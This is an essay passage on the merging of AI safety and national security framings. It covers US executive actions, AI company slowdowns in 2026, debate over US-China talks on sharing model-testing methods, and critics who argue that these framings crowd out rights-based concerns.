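Many people who worry about safety now use the language of security, probably because governments listen to it. Rendall and colleagues, for example, name three dangers of racing to superintelligence: a country might be overtaken, it might start a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. The first two are traditional national security concerns, so a reader who is sceptical about the third still has reasons to accept their advice.

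President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 combined the framings in law. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law intended for military supplies. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long made both arguments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* (2026), he wrote in January that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His proposals included chip export controls, safety research and transparency rules.

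These aims came into conflict in September, when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported his warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Altman, who slowed some of OpenAI's work that month, said that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow down.

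A company that justifies caution by its lead has less reason to be cautious as the lead shrinks. This makes the talks with China important for safety as well as diplomacy. Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

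American experts disagree about how far such talks should go. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend modest talks on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI that exclude export controls. Ding (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear explosions while remaining enemies. For example, the United States openly shared its work on electronic locks for nuclear weapons because a safer Soviet arsenal was good for Americans too.

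In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), McGuire thinks that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and wants narrow talks combined with as much pressure as possible from export controls. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) advises talking but signing nothing, because binding agreements restrain only the countries that keep them. The Soviet biological weapons programme illustrates that danger. But exchanging testing methods requires much less trust than a ban, since each country can try the methods on its own models and ignore any that do not work.

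Even some people in the security field now doubt that competition is enough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven during the Google protest, wrote for CNAS in 2026 that AI was advancing too fast for either country to treat competition alone as a strategy.

Critics on the ethics side argue instead that safety and security together leave little room for other concerns. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that governments set up task forces for hypothetical future systems while laws on workplace rights and surveillance fall further behind. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar argument about funding, noting that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

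Attention to one danger sometimes comes at the expense of another. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, gave up work on bias when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. But a single test can reveal both a safety fault and discrimination, and the money involved is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious law based largely on rights, bans uses such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, but does not apply to AI built only for military or national security purposes.
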